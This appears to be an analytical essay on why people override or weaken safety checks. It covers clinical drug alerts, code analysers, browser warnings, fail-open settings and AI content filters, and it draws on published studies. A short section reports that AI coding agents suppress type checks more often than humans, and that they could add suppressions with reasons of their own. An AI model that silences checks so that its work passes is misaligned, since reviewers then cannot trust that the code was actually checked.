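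These doctors overrode alerts selectively, but they still let through a small group of orders that carried much of the risk. An overall override rate can't show that selectivity, and neither can the approval rates for coding agents.

### Whether repetition causes overrides

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians between 2010 and 2013, covering drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as a test that was due.

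About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient within the year. The likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder fell by 10 percent for every rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, and by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit.

Two other results fit the usual idea of fatigue less well. Clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. When the clinics introduced new reminders, acceptance did not start high and then decline, as it should have if people had gradually stopped noticing them. Clinicians may therefore dismiss alerts less because they are tired than because repeated alerts add little information. For example, a doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient and decided to continue the drug learns nothing from seeing it again.

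Even this study can't establish that useless alerts caused the overrides. Patients who set off many reminders are often sicker, and a doctor may sensibly put off a routine test to deal with something urgent. Override logs can't establish the cause either. A doctor may dismiss an alert because earlier ones were false, because the clinic is running late or because this particular alert is wrong, and the log entry is the same in each case. The reason the doctor selects isn't reliable evidence, since picking the first item on the list may be the quickest way past the alert. Separating these causes requires experiments that change the alerts, such as a randomised trial of a near-absolute block on a drug order.

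*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot at Boston Medical Center that changed the alarms on heart monitors. Many of the alarms sounded briefly and then stopped by themselves, so nurses had little reason to respond. The hospital removed audible alarms that needed no action, adjusted the heart-rate limits, and required nurses to attend to the remaining heart-rate alarms. The average number of audible alarms on the pilot unit fell 89 percent, from 87,823 a week to 9,967.

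Staff and patients were more satisfied afterwards, and the researchers found no harm from missed heart problems. There were half as many emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped, but this is weak evidence because such emergencies are rare on a single unit and there was no comparison unit. Because these emergencies are rare, a short pilot without a missed one also can't rule out a small increase in risk. The hospital loosened some limits and also made the remaining alarms harder to ignore, so the result doesn't show that loosening alone would have been safe.

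## Warnings and disabled checks in software development

Software development is the field whose checks most resemble formal gates, because programs automatically check new code against fixed rules, often before it takes effect. Developers often silence these checks by writing instructions into the code, where anyone can count them years later. Some companies have also shown developers similar warnings in different ways and compared the responses, which is more informative than a log of overrides.

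### Four checks and how developers silence them

| Check | What it does | Example of a failure | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Reads code without running it and reports likely faults | A program takes a lock and never releases it | A comment in the code that hides the warning, such as `# pylint: disable=unused-import` |
| Type checker | Checks that each value is of the kind the code expects | A function that needs a number receives text | A comment such as `# type: ignore` |
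| Pre-commit hook | Runs a script on the developer's own computer before recording a change | The change contains a password | The `--no-verify` option, which skips the script |
| Required merge check | Keeps a change out of the shared code until a test passes on a server | The change breaks the login page | An administrator merges it anyway, if the settings allow this |

The type checker is the closest to a formal gate because it applies exact rules. Many static analysers only warn, and they miss some faults.

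The comments in the first two rows are inline suppressions. A suppression starts as an override of one warning, but it stays in force, so it can hide a new fault that nobody has considered if someone later edits the code it covers. Skipping a hook is a bypass that leaves no trace in the recorded change, so researchers can't count skipped hooks by reading code. An administrator's merge may appear in the hosting service's records, but not in the code. Studies of code therefore measure inline suppressions much better than the other routes.

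### When developers stop reading reports

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what the developers of Coverity's static analyser learned from about 700 customers. In their experience, when more than 30 percent of a tool's reports are false, people can easily start to ignore it and overlook real faults among the false ones. They then trust the tool less and dismiss its more complicated reports as false too, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20 percent false reports from its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false reports to finding more bugs.

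These percentages are shares of reports, whereas a false rejection rate is a share of safe items. If people tolerate at most a share $\phi$ of false reports, then in the earlier notation the false rejection rate can be at most

$$f=\frac{sp}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

The hypothetical gate catches about 10 hazards a day among 10,000 outputs. If at most 30 percent of its rejections could be false, it would be allowed about four false rejections a day, or one in every 2,350 safe outputs. Even the improved version, which rejects 0.4 percent of safe outputs, makes about 40 false rejections a day. Static analysers can meet the limit because faults in code are common. Bessey and colleagues report that a decent tool always finds serious errors in a large system that nobody has checked before.

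The 30 percent figure is a vendor's rule of thumb, and part of the problem is that customers often called true reports false. One programmer insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, which it does not, and a heated argument did not change his mind. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because the errors were difficult to explain to users, though not too difficult to find. Users could also dismiss a formal checker's result as false if it correctly refutes a property but the explanation is unreadable.

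Managers had their own reasons to resist a better checker. One company fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that Coverity's tool had reported, then installed a new version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the new total seemed to undo his team's work. Some companies refused to upgrade the tool before a release. Bessey and colleagues saw this most often at companies that used it as a gate on releases, where a better checker would have been most useful. Whoever controls the release schedule can therefore keep a gate weak by refusing to improve the checker, even if the gate's rules stay the same.

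### Google's limits on false reports

In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) count a report as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A true report therefore counts as an effective false positive if the developer misunderstands it and doesn't act on it, while a mistaken report does not if it prompts the developer to tidy the code.

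Google's limit on effective false positives depends on how much a report disrupts work. A check that stops code from building must produce none. A check that comments during code review, when another engineer reads a change before it joins the shared code, may produce up to 10 percent. At the hypothetical gate, 10 percent would allow about one false rejection a day. Sadowski and colleagues say that they first chose this number somewhat arbitrarily, but that it suits developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

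During review, engineers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each report. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser exceeds 10 percent, the team responsible switches the analyser off until its authors improve it. Each day in January 2018, engineers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, a ratio of about 5 percent. The team has rarely had to switch an analyser off permanently.

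The clicks measure whether engineers find a report useful, which isn't always the same as whether it is correct. For example, one check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong. It was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the engineers had used others. The team added this explanation to the message, and the complaints stopped. If the team had believed the complaints, it would have loosened a correct check.

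Switching off checks that engineers dislike is a reasonable policy for most of Google's checks, because the company can usually replace faulty code on its servers quickly and at fairly low cost. It would be dangerous for a gate meant to prevent rare, irreversible harm.

Google's compiler engineers found that developers ignored warnings, so they turned some checks into errors that stop the build. Before enabling an error, they ran the check on all of Google's code and prepared fixes for every existing violation. Of the developers surveyed after receiving such a fix, 57 percent were happy with it, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent responded negatively.

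Some teams later asked for checks that would block their own changes, usually very specific ones with no false positives. So developers sometimes want stricter gates, at least when the gates block only work they agree is faulty.

### Same analysis, different timing

Google's first attempts to use a static analyser called FindBugs failed, although it found real bugs. In 2006 the company ran it every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on its warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16 percent of those reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix in code that already seemed to work.

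In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano and colleagues (2019) describe first running the company's analyser, Infer, overnight on all its Android code. They picked 20 to 30 problems and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it, but almost nobody acted on them. When they had Infer comment on changes during code review instead, developers fixed more than 70 percent of the problems it reported. The analysis was the same and, according to the paper, so was its false positive rate, which they had believed to be below 20 percent.

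The base-rate arithmetic can't explain this difference, because the share of false reports did not change. Facebook's developers gave two reasons. Overnight reports interrupted other work, while comments in code review came when they were already thinking about the code. Comments on their own changes were also usually relevant to them, while an old problem might have been introduced by someone who had left the company.

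The second reason shows that more than timing changed. In code review, Infer normally reported only new problems, to the person who had probably just caused them. That developer also needed another engineer's approval at that point. At Google, reviewers typically withhold approval until the developer has dealt with their comments, including automated ones. If Facebook's reviewers did the same, some of the effect came from the need for approval. Distefano and colleagues were evaluating their own tool, without a control group, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance or a small error in the false positive rate.

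A fast gate has this advantage automatically because it responds while the person is still attempting the action it checks, but a slow gate may lose it. Facebook aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, and its engineers thought a comment arriving after an hour or more could be too late.

Facebook also accepts more false reports for security and privacy problems, where the potential harm is greater. It sends some of those reports to security engineers, who decide whether to raise the problem with the developer. This seems a better model for a high-stakes gate than one limit on false reports for every kind of problem, because the first person to judge a report has the job of finding hazards. However, the company says that people act on more than 80 percent of the security analyser's reports, so its security engineers may not have had to tolerate many false ones.

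### How long suppressions last and what they hide

The most detailed count of suppressions is in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They found 7,357 inline suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use the analyser Pylint, or 1.1 per thousand lines of code. One project accounted for 3,200 of them, and 14 had none. The count leaves out warnings that developers switched off for a whole project in a configuration file, which 26 of the 46 projects used. Those settings also loosen the check, and they can hide far more warnings than a single inline comment.

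Most of the suppressions were for minor issues. About 35 percent were for naming, style and other conventions, and roughly 10 percent were for possible bugs and runtime errors. Only 39 suppressions were for security.

Hu and colleagues also tracked suppressions over time in ten of the projects and found that the number in a project generally grew. Many suppressions lasted less than a year, but some that developers added to one project in April 2015 were still there in August 2023. The short lifetimes are partly a result of when the study period ended, since a suppression added shortly before the last version studied may survive for years.

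Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions of these projects, 952 no longer hid any warning, sometimes because a developer had fixed the underlying problem and left the comment behind. Six of these leftover suppressions later hid new warnings. Altogether, the researchers found 59 suppressions that came to hide at least 184 additional warnings, probably unintentionally. In 36 of these cases, the new warning came from an edit by someone other than the person who had added the suppression.

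Scope made a large difference. Whole-file suppressions made up about 6 percent of those in the latest versions but 34 of the 59 unintended cases. One of them hid three warnings at first and later hid 56 more. Single-line suppressions were more than half of the total but accounted for only four cases. At a formal gate, an exception for one output would likewise be much safer than one for a whole class of outputs.

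Tool makers can also have their tools report warning suppressions that no longer do anything. Pylint can do this, but only if someone turns the option on. Archie Cobbs (2025) proposed a similar warning for the Java compiler in *RFR*, a request for review on a mailing list for Java's developers.

### Whether the suppressions were justified

Hu and colleagues attribute 34.4 percent of suppressions to false positives, the most common reason. By contrast, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that only a small share of suppressions in Java projects were due to false positives, and that many left technical debt, shortcuts that make later work harder.

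The two results differ less than they appear to, because more than half of the warnings in Hu and colleagues' analysis of reasons came from student projects. In those projects, one outdated component caused 51 false positives. Among the 206 warnings from the professional Python projects, 63 (31 percent) were false positives. In 100 cases (49 percent), developers understood and agreed with the warning but decided not to act. Usually they preferred their own coding conventions, and in 26 cases they thought the fix was too much work for its importance.

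Many of these decisions were sensible. Renaming a function to satisfy a style rule can make the code less consistent with a library it uses. Changing old code can also break it, so many of Coverity's customers recorded their existing errors and fixed only new ones. The programmer Dan Abramov defends suppressing warnings for the few false positives and special cases. He also describes a rule at Facebook that forbade developers to suppress certain other rules, which the teams in charge chose.

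Removing a noisy check may also make people pay more attention to the rest. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes important signals getting lost among noisy, less important ones, with hundreds of tasks in a single engineer's backlog. Google's developers asked for more checks once they trusted the existing ones, which is what we'd expect if removing noisy checks works. But Google had also improved the timing and the messages and added automatic fixes, so its experience doesn't show how much the removals contributed. Google didn't report how many serious bugs it missed because an analyser was switched off.

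The stakes in software development are also usually lower than in the accidents at Chernobyl or with the Therac-25. When Coverity's staff showed potential customers a serious memory error, some shrugged and said that the program would crash and they would get a call. People may be more careful to keep a check in place when a missed hazard could kill someone, though the machine operators in the German surveys bypassed guards that protected their own hands.

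### Checks on AI-written code

AI systems now write code that must pass these checks, and they can also silence the checks. In TypeScript projects, AI agents use constructs that switch off type checking more often than human developers, yet projects accept the agents' changes at a higher rate. Easier tasks may explain the higher rate, but it suggests that the extra suppressions don't deter reviewers much.

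An AI agent can be right to suppress an error. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript code. If an agent can't remove a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a `@ts-expect-error` comment. If the error looks like a real bug, the agent also marks the place for a person to review. This comment is more useful than most suppressions because the type checker reports an error once there is nothing left to suppress.

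The documentation for thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter*, a small open-source tool, proposes a stricter arrangement. The tool looks for suppression comments and skipped tests and requires a recorded reason and human approval for each, so that AI assistants can't silently bypass a check. A written reason is a weak safeguard by itself, since an assistant can write one as easily as it can add the suppression. Human approval adds more protection, provided the person reads the code and not just the reason.

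AI systems have also begun to check code by commenting on changes during code review. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classifies developers' replies to such comments. Developers accepted the feedback in 114 discussions, and in 112 they answered that the code was a deliberate design decision. That answer can be correct, but a developer would also give it about a fault they had introduced on purpose to save time, and a reader can't tell which is the case from the replies alone.

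## Experiments on false alarms, hard stops and warnings

Facebook's developers acted on far more reports once the company moved the reports into code review, but the move changed several things at once. An experimenter can change only the share of alarms that are false, or only the effort needed to get past a block, and see how people's behavior changes.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the earliest experiments on false alarms. He warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again. The second warning frightened them less, and he called this drop in fear the false alarm effect. In further experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), he varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tried to restore the warnings' credibility by explaining why earlier alarms had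 been false.

In some versions, the volunteers could protect themselves at any time during three minutes of warnings. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective action depended mainly on when people made this decision, so he next used instructions to change how long they had to decide. Less fear does not necessarily mean less protective action. A reviewer can be calm about a blocked item and still check it properly, so a drop in fear is only indirect evidence about overrides.

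In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of them or none. In his dissertation on the same students, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses* (1993), Bliss found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

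Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share $v$ of alarms are true and a person answers that same share at random, the chance of making the right choice on any one alarm is

$$v^2+(1-v)^2.$$

When 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them would be right 62.5 percent of the time, whereas someone who answered every alarm would be right 75 percent of the time. At the hypothetical gate with 5 percent false rejections, only 1.9 percent of blocks are real, so a reviewer who matched that rate by upholding 1.9 percent of blocks at random would let about 98 percent of all hazards through. This estimate extrapolates to a rate far below any that Bliss and colleagues tested, and it assumes that the reviewer has no information except the block itself.

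In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which a total of 256 participants did a simulated quality-control job with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When participants could not check an alarm against other data and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number of them. This effect was much weaker when they could check. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but giving participants an additional task did.

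When a formal checker refutes a property, it can often supply evidence for the reviewer to check, such as a run of the program that breaks the rule. An "unknown" verdict usually comes without such evidence, so the reviewer is in the same position as the participants who had only the alarm. Even with evidence, a reviewer with a long backlog may be little better off.

### Whether a false alarm is worse than a miss

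Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 of the 80 main trials. One of these gave only false alarms, and the other made only misses. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

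| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Accuracy at telling failures from normal readings ($d'$, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Alarm with 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |
| Alarm with 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |

The alarm that gave false alarms was worse than no alarm on both measures. The alarm that had misses did not differ significantly from no alarm on either measure, but the experiment had only eight people in each group and could have been too small to detect some harm.

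False alarms also affected what people did when the alarm was silent. During the silence, people whose alarm gave false alarms had worse joystick control than people with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They didn't need to look until the alarm sounded, since it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how far each type of error affects people's responses to both alarms and silence. If false alarms have the same effect at a safety gate, frequent false rejections could make people doubt its approvals too. Their extra checking might catch some hazards the gate missed, but it would also add work at a gate that people already find too slow.

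The students still responded to 93 percent of the true alarms from the system with false alarms, although only 40 of its 72 alarms (56 percent) were true. Probability matching would predict a much lower figure. The students probably did better because they could read the gauge, and they took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as people with the perfect system. The false alarms therefore mostly slowed them down, but they also responded to about a third of the false alarms.

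*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. It combined 35 results from 20 studies, mostly of people doing two tasks at once. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite the synthesis for a figure of about 75 percent and add that people may keep depending on an aid that is less reliable than that.

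Neither number is a safe target for a gate. Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid classifies correctly. The hypothetical gate with 5 percent false rejections is right 95 percent of the time, yet 98 percent of its blocks are false. The two faulty alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were both 60 percent reliable, but only one was clearly worse than no alarm.

### When false alarms do not put people off

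Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. Participants used a forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. They followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

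Outside the laboratory, frequent false alarms do not always make people less likely to respond to warnings. About 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their estimates were unrelated to the local rate.

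This is survey evidence, and people may misreport what they do in a storm. But it is compatible with the experiments, because people can learn to discount false alarms only when they recognise them as false. In Dixon and colleagues' study, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the participant had been right. Someone who hears a tornado warning and sees no tornado may reasonably think that it touched down a few miles away. Whoever wrote a blocked output is more like the participant in the study, except that their only feedback may be their own firm belief that the output was fine.

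### A prescription that was hard to override

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a near-absolute block on ordering the two together at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. A clinician can get past such a block only by taking extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to standard practice.

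The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the group with the block and after 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the control group. Few hospital alert logs allow such a clean comparison, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A gate that is hard to override does prevent some overrides, though clinicians in the group with the block still ordered the drug again after 43 percent of alerts.

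The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, none of the four was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people", by which he may have meant the delays themselves.

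At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the block stopped roughly 85 additional orders. Four patients had their treatment delayed, or one for every 21 additional orders stopped. If a delay and a serious bleed were equally bad, the block would do more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of those orders would otherwise have led to a serious bleed. If a bleed is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to one in 210. The trial can't show whether the block met either threshold, because it counted orders rather than bleeds. The four patients whose treatment was delayed can be identified, but patients who avoided a bleed can't. That difference would create pressure to weaken any gate that works, even one that does more good than harm.

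The board was responsible for protecting patients, not for keeping a schedule, and it acted on evidence that the block was endangering some of them. A faster way to get an exception for urgent cases might have kept most of the block's benefit, but nobody tested one in the trial.

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a softer alternative to a hard stop for prescribing warfarin with a group of common painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert before they could continue, but it reduced joint prescribing no more than the passive commercial alert did. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that nearly all the alerts improved prescribing. But it also mentions one that, like the warfarin block, was linked to patient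 harm: surgical infections increased after an alert was introduced to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### Browser certificate warnings

When a browser opens an encrypted website, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. The check follows exact rules about names, dates and signatures. If it fails, somebody may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. The check can't distinguish between these causes, so the browser's warning resembles an unknown verdict that the user may override.

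In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through about 70 percent of the certificate warnings in Chrome and 33 percent of those in Firefox. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so Felt and colleagues tested several designs on Chrome users in *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), recording 130,754 warnings. With an imitation of Firefox's warning, the share of users who proceeded fell from about 68 to 56 percent. Adding a picture to Chrome's own warning made almost no difference.

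A later redesign had a larger effect. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues simplified the text, made the button for turning back prominent and put the link for proceeding behind another click. Nearly 30 percent more of all users turned back. The researchers had also hoped that people would understand the danger better, but they reported that they had failed at this. People can therefore obey a well-designed warning without knowing why. That is fine when the warning is right, but less reassuring if the owner of a gate wants reviewers to tell false rejections from correct ones.

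Extra clicks seem to deter people less than one might expect, because someone who has decided to proceed will usually click again. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but most people who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third. For warnings about malicious sites, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, yet more of its users proceeded.

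In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Joel Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to proceed past a warning. Asking again on every visit annoys people who have already judged the warning false, but never asking again makes one mistake permanent. After a field experiment with six policies, Chrome adopted a one-week limit. A similar expiry date would also have removed many of the old suppressions that developers leave in code.

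These proceed rates are now out of date. Free, automated certificates have made encryption normal and renewal less dependent on anyone's memory. Websites can also make browsers refuse any connection with a faulty certificate, leaving the user no option to proceed. Google's engineers found that more than half of Chrome's certificate errors came from the user's own device or network, for instance a wrong clock, and they improved the browser's checks to identify some of these causes without making the checks less strict. In October 2025, Google announced that a year later Chrome would by default ask users before their first visit to a public site without encryption. Few people should see this warning often.

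### What the participants could not change

The experiments support the prediction that false alarms reduce compliance, provided people can tell that the alarms were false. The effect of effort was less consistent. Having to call the pharmacy deterred many clinicians, a compulsory response to an alert deterred almost none, and a third click in Firefox did little. This may be because the pharmacy call brought in another person, who might ask for a reason. But the warfarin alerts and the painkiller alerts also concerned different drugs, so the results could differ because clinicians thought one combination was more dangerous than the other.

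A low override rate may also hide bypasses. If someone turns back at Chrome's warning and opens the same site in another browser, Chrome records the warning as heeded. With its ten-minute limit, the warfarin trial could similarly have missed a clinician who ordered the drug an hour later.

Most of the laboratory studies lasted about an hour, and participants risked losing only a small bonus. Dixon and colleagues paid nine dollars an hour plus bonuses. The Philadelphia trial was the most realistic of the group because its clinicians had real patients and worked with the block for months. But they could only respond to the block when it appeared. They could not raise its threshold, exempt a ward or switch it off, and the students and browser users had no such control either. These experiments therefore measure overrides and provide almost no evidence about waivers, loosening or narrowing. People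 with authority over a gate make those decisions, often in meetings.

None of the participants had a manager who needed the blocked item released by a deadline. An experiment that added such a deadline and let teams change the gate's settings would be expensive to run at realistic stakes, and it would be unethical if the hazard were serious.

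## What happens when the checker fails or times out

The people who run a gate can weaken it without changing its rules or threshold, by changing what happens when the checker fails. Every checker sometimes crashes, loses its connection or times out, and somebody has to decide in advance whether the gate then lets everything through (fail-open) or blocks everything (fail-closed). This is often a one-line setting. It has no effect while the checker is working, so accuracy tests usually miss it, and someone who switches it to fail-open after an outage may think of the change as a repair.

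The standard answer in computer security is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed this principle, which they called "fail-safe defaults", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argue that a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which is safe because people will quickly detect it, while a mistake in a system that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let somebody in and may go unnoticed (quoted on the security blog Shostack + Friends, 2005).

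They are right about detection, but people notice a refusal quickly because it stops their work, and then want it fixed. Suppose the checker in the hypothetical gate with 0.4 percent false rejections fails or times out on a random 1 percent of outputs. If the gate fails closed, it blocks about 100 safe outputs a day on top of the usual 40. If it fails open, it lets through one more hazard about every ten days. The gate's owners will hear about the 100 blocked outputs but may never learn about the hazard.

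The fail-open gate misses about 2 percent of hazards overall, instead of 1 percent. But if an attacker can make the checker fail, nearly all of that attacker's hazards get through, however reliable the checker is on average.

### Browsers that ignored missing answers

Web browsers had this problem for years. A website's certificate ties a cryptographic key to the site's name, and in 2014 certificates typically lasted several years. If someone stole the key, the site's owner could ask the certificate authority that issued the certificate to revoke it. Browsers checked for revocations by asking the authority's server, mostly through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If they got no answer, they connected anyway. Engineers call this soft-fail, and they call refusing to connect hard-fail.

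The Google engineer Adam Langley explains in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) why every browser chose soft-fail. Connections to the certificate authorities' servers sometimes failed even when there was no attack. Hotel networks, for example, often required guests to log in on an encrypted page while blocking access to those servers, so a strict browser could not have got past the login. If every browser had used hard-fail, an attacker could also have taken down many websites at once by overwhelming one authority's server.

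These are good reasons for soft-fail, but it made the revocation check nearly useless. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the user's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the check too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because it works 99 percent of the time but fails when it is needed. An attacker who couldn't block the check could still attach an answer issued before the revocation, since answers stayed valid for days. A successful check also took a median of about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the certificate authority which sites people visited.

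Critics at the software company GRC argued that soft-fail still protected people who had downloaded a list of revoked certificates before the attack. Langley replied in ImperialViolet (2014) that browsers preferred OCSP, whose answers cover only one certificate, so most people would not have had such a list. He accepted that soft-fail is useful for checking signed programs, because an attacker who can email someone a program often can't intercept that person's revocation checks. A fail-open gate can therefore still be useful against attackers who can't make it fail.

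A fail-open gate can also break without anyone noticing. agwa.name's *google ocsp is down* describes an outage of Google's revocation server. Chrome no longer used such servers, and Edge, Safari and Firefox allowed connections when they got no proper answer, so few users would have had reason to complain.

Browser makers eventually solved much of the problem by moving revocation information into the browser. Chrome began to receive a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker would have to block updates continuously from the time of the revocation to defeat this, which is much harder than blocking one check during an attack. Chrome's list was far from complete, as both GRC and Langley said. Firefox now stores a fuller list locally, updates it every 12 hours and consults it for each new connection, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. A local list makes it more realistic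 to refuse a connection when a check gets no answer, and Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* gives such refusal as the aim "to the greatest extent possible".

The changeover seems to have left a gap in revocation checking. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, stopped offering OCSP for new certificates, and a user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox was accepting revoked ones. The user had expected the new system to be active from Firefox 137, the desktop version given in the engineers' post. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* (2025) says production use began with Firefox 142.

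Langley also suggested requiring websites to supply a recent answer along with the certificate. The site can then fetch the answer in advance and retry if the authority's server is down, while the browser can safely reject a certificate that arrives without one. A formal gate could work similarly. Whoever wants an output released would get the proof beforehand, and the gate would only have to check it, which is usually quick. This helps if the prover is slow or broken, but not if nobody can find a proof.

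### A check that can halt a cluster

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on a group of machines, lets administrators choose, for each check, what happens if it can't be completed. Before Kubernetes creates or changes anything, it can send the request to a separate program called an admission webhook, which might, for example, reject software from an unapproved source. If the webhook doesn't respond within the time limit, which is 10 seconds by default and 30 at most, the policy "Fail" blocks the request and "Ignore" lets it through. The default was Ignore while the feature was in beta and became Fail in the stable version, released in 2019.

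The checking program often runs inside the cluster it guards, so a crash in that one program can leave the cluster unable to repair itself. Suppose the policy is Fail, the check covers every new copy of any program, and the checking program crashes. Kubernetes tries to start a new copy of it, but first needs the checker's approval, and the checker isn't running. Kubernetes can't replace any other program that crashes either, though software that is already running keeps running. If the check also covers the machines' regular status reports, Kubernetes may treat healthy machines as dead.

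Kubernetes never sends changes to the webhooks' own settings through the webhooks, so an administrator can bypass a broken check by deleting it, which lets the cluster recover. This is the right thing to do in an outage, but once the cluster works again, nobody is under much pressure to restore the check.

Administrators can prevent the deadlock by exempting the checker and the cluster's core services. The gate then covers less, for a good reason, but anyone who can put software in the exempt area avoids the check. Newer versions of Kubernetes can also evaluate many rules inside the server that receives the requests, which removes the risk of losing contact with a separate program. As with browsers, moving the check closer makes a fail-closed rule easier to keep.

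### AI gates that block on errors

Developers of AI filters face the same choice. Microsoft has said in its documentation for the Azure OpenAI service that if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the service completes the request without filtering and includes an error message in the response. A customer's software will discard the unfiltered answer only if someone has programmed it to check for that message.

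Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, chose the opposite rule for a filter that looks for passwords, personal data and confidential information in developers' requests to a coding agent. A language model classifies each request, and the filter blocks the request if the model takes longer than 10 seconds, returns an error, or gives an answer that the software can't read or doesn't recognise. They argue that leaked data can't be recalled, whereas a false rejection only inconveniences the developer.

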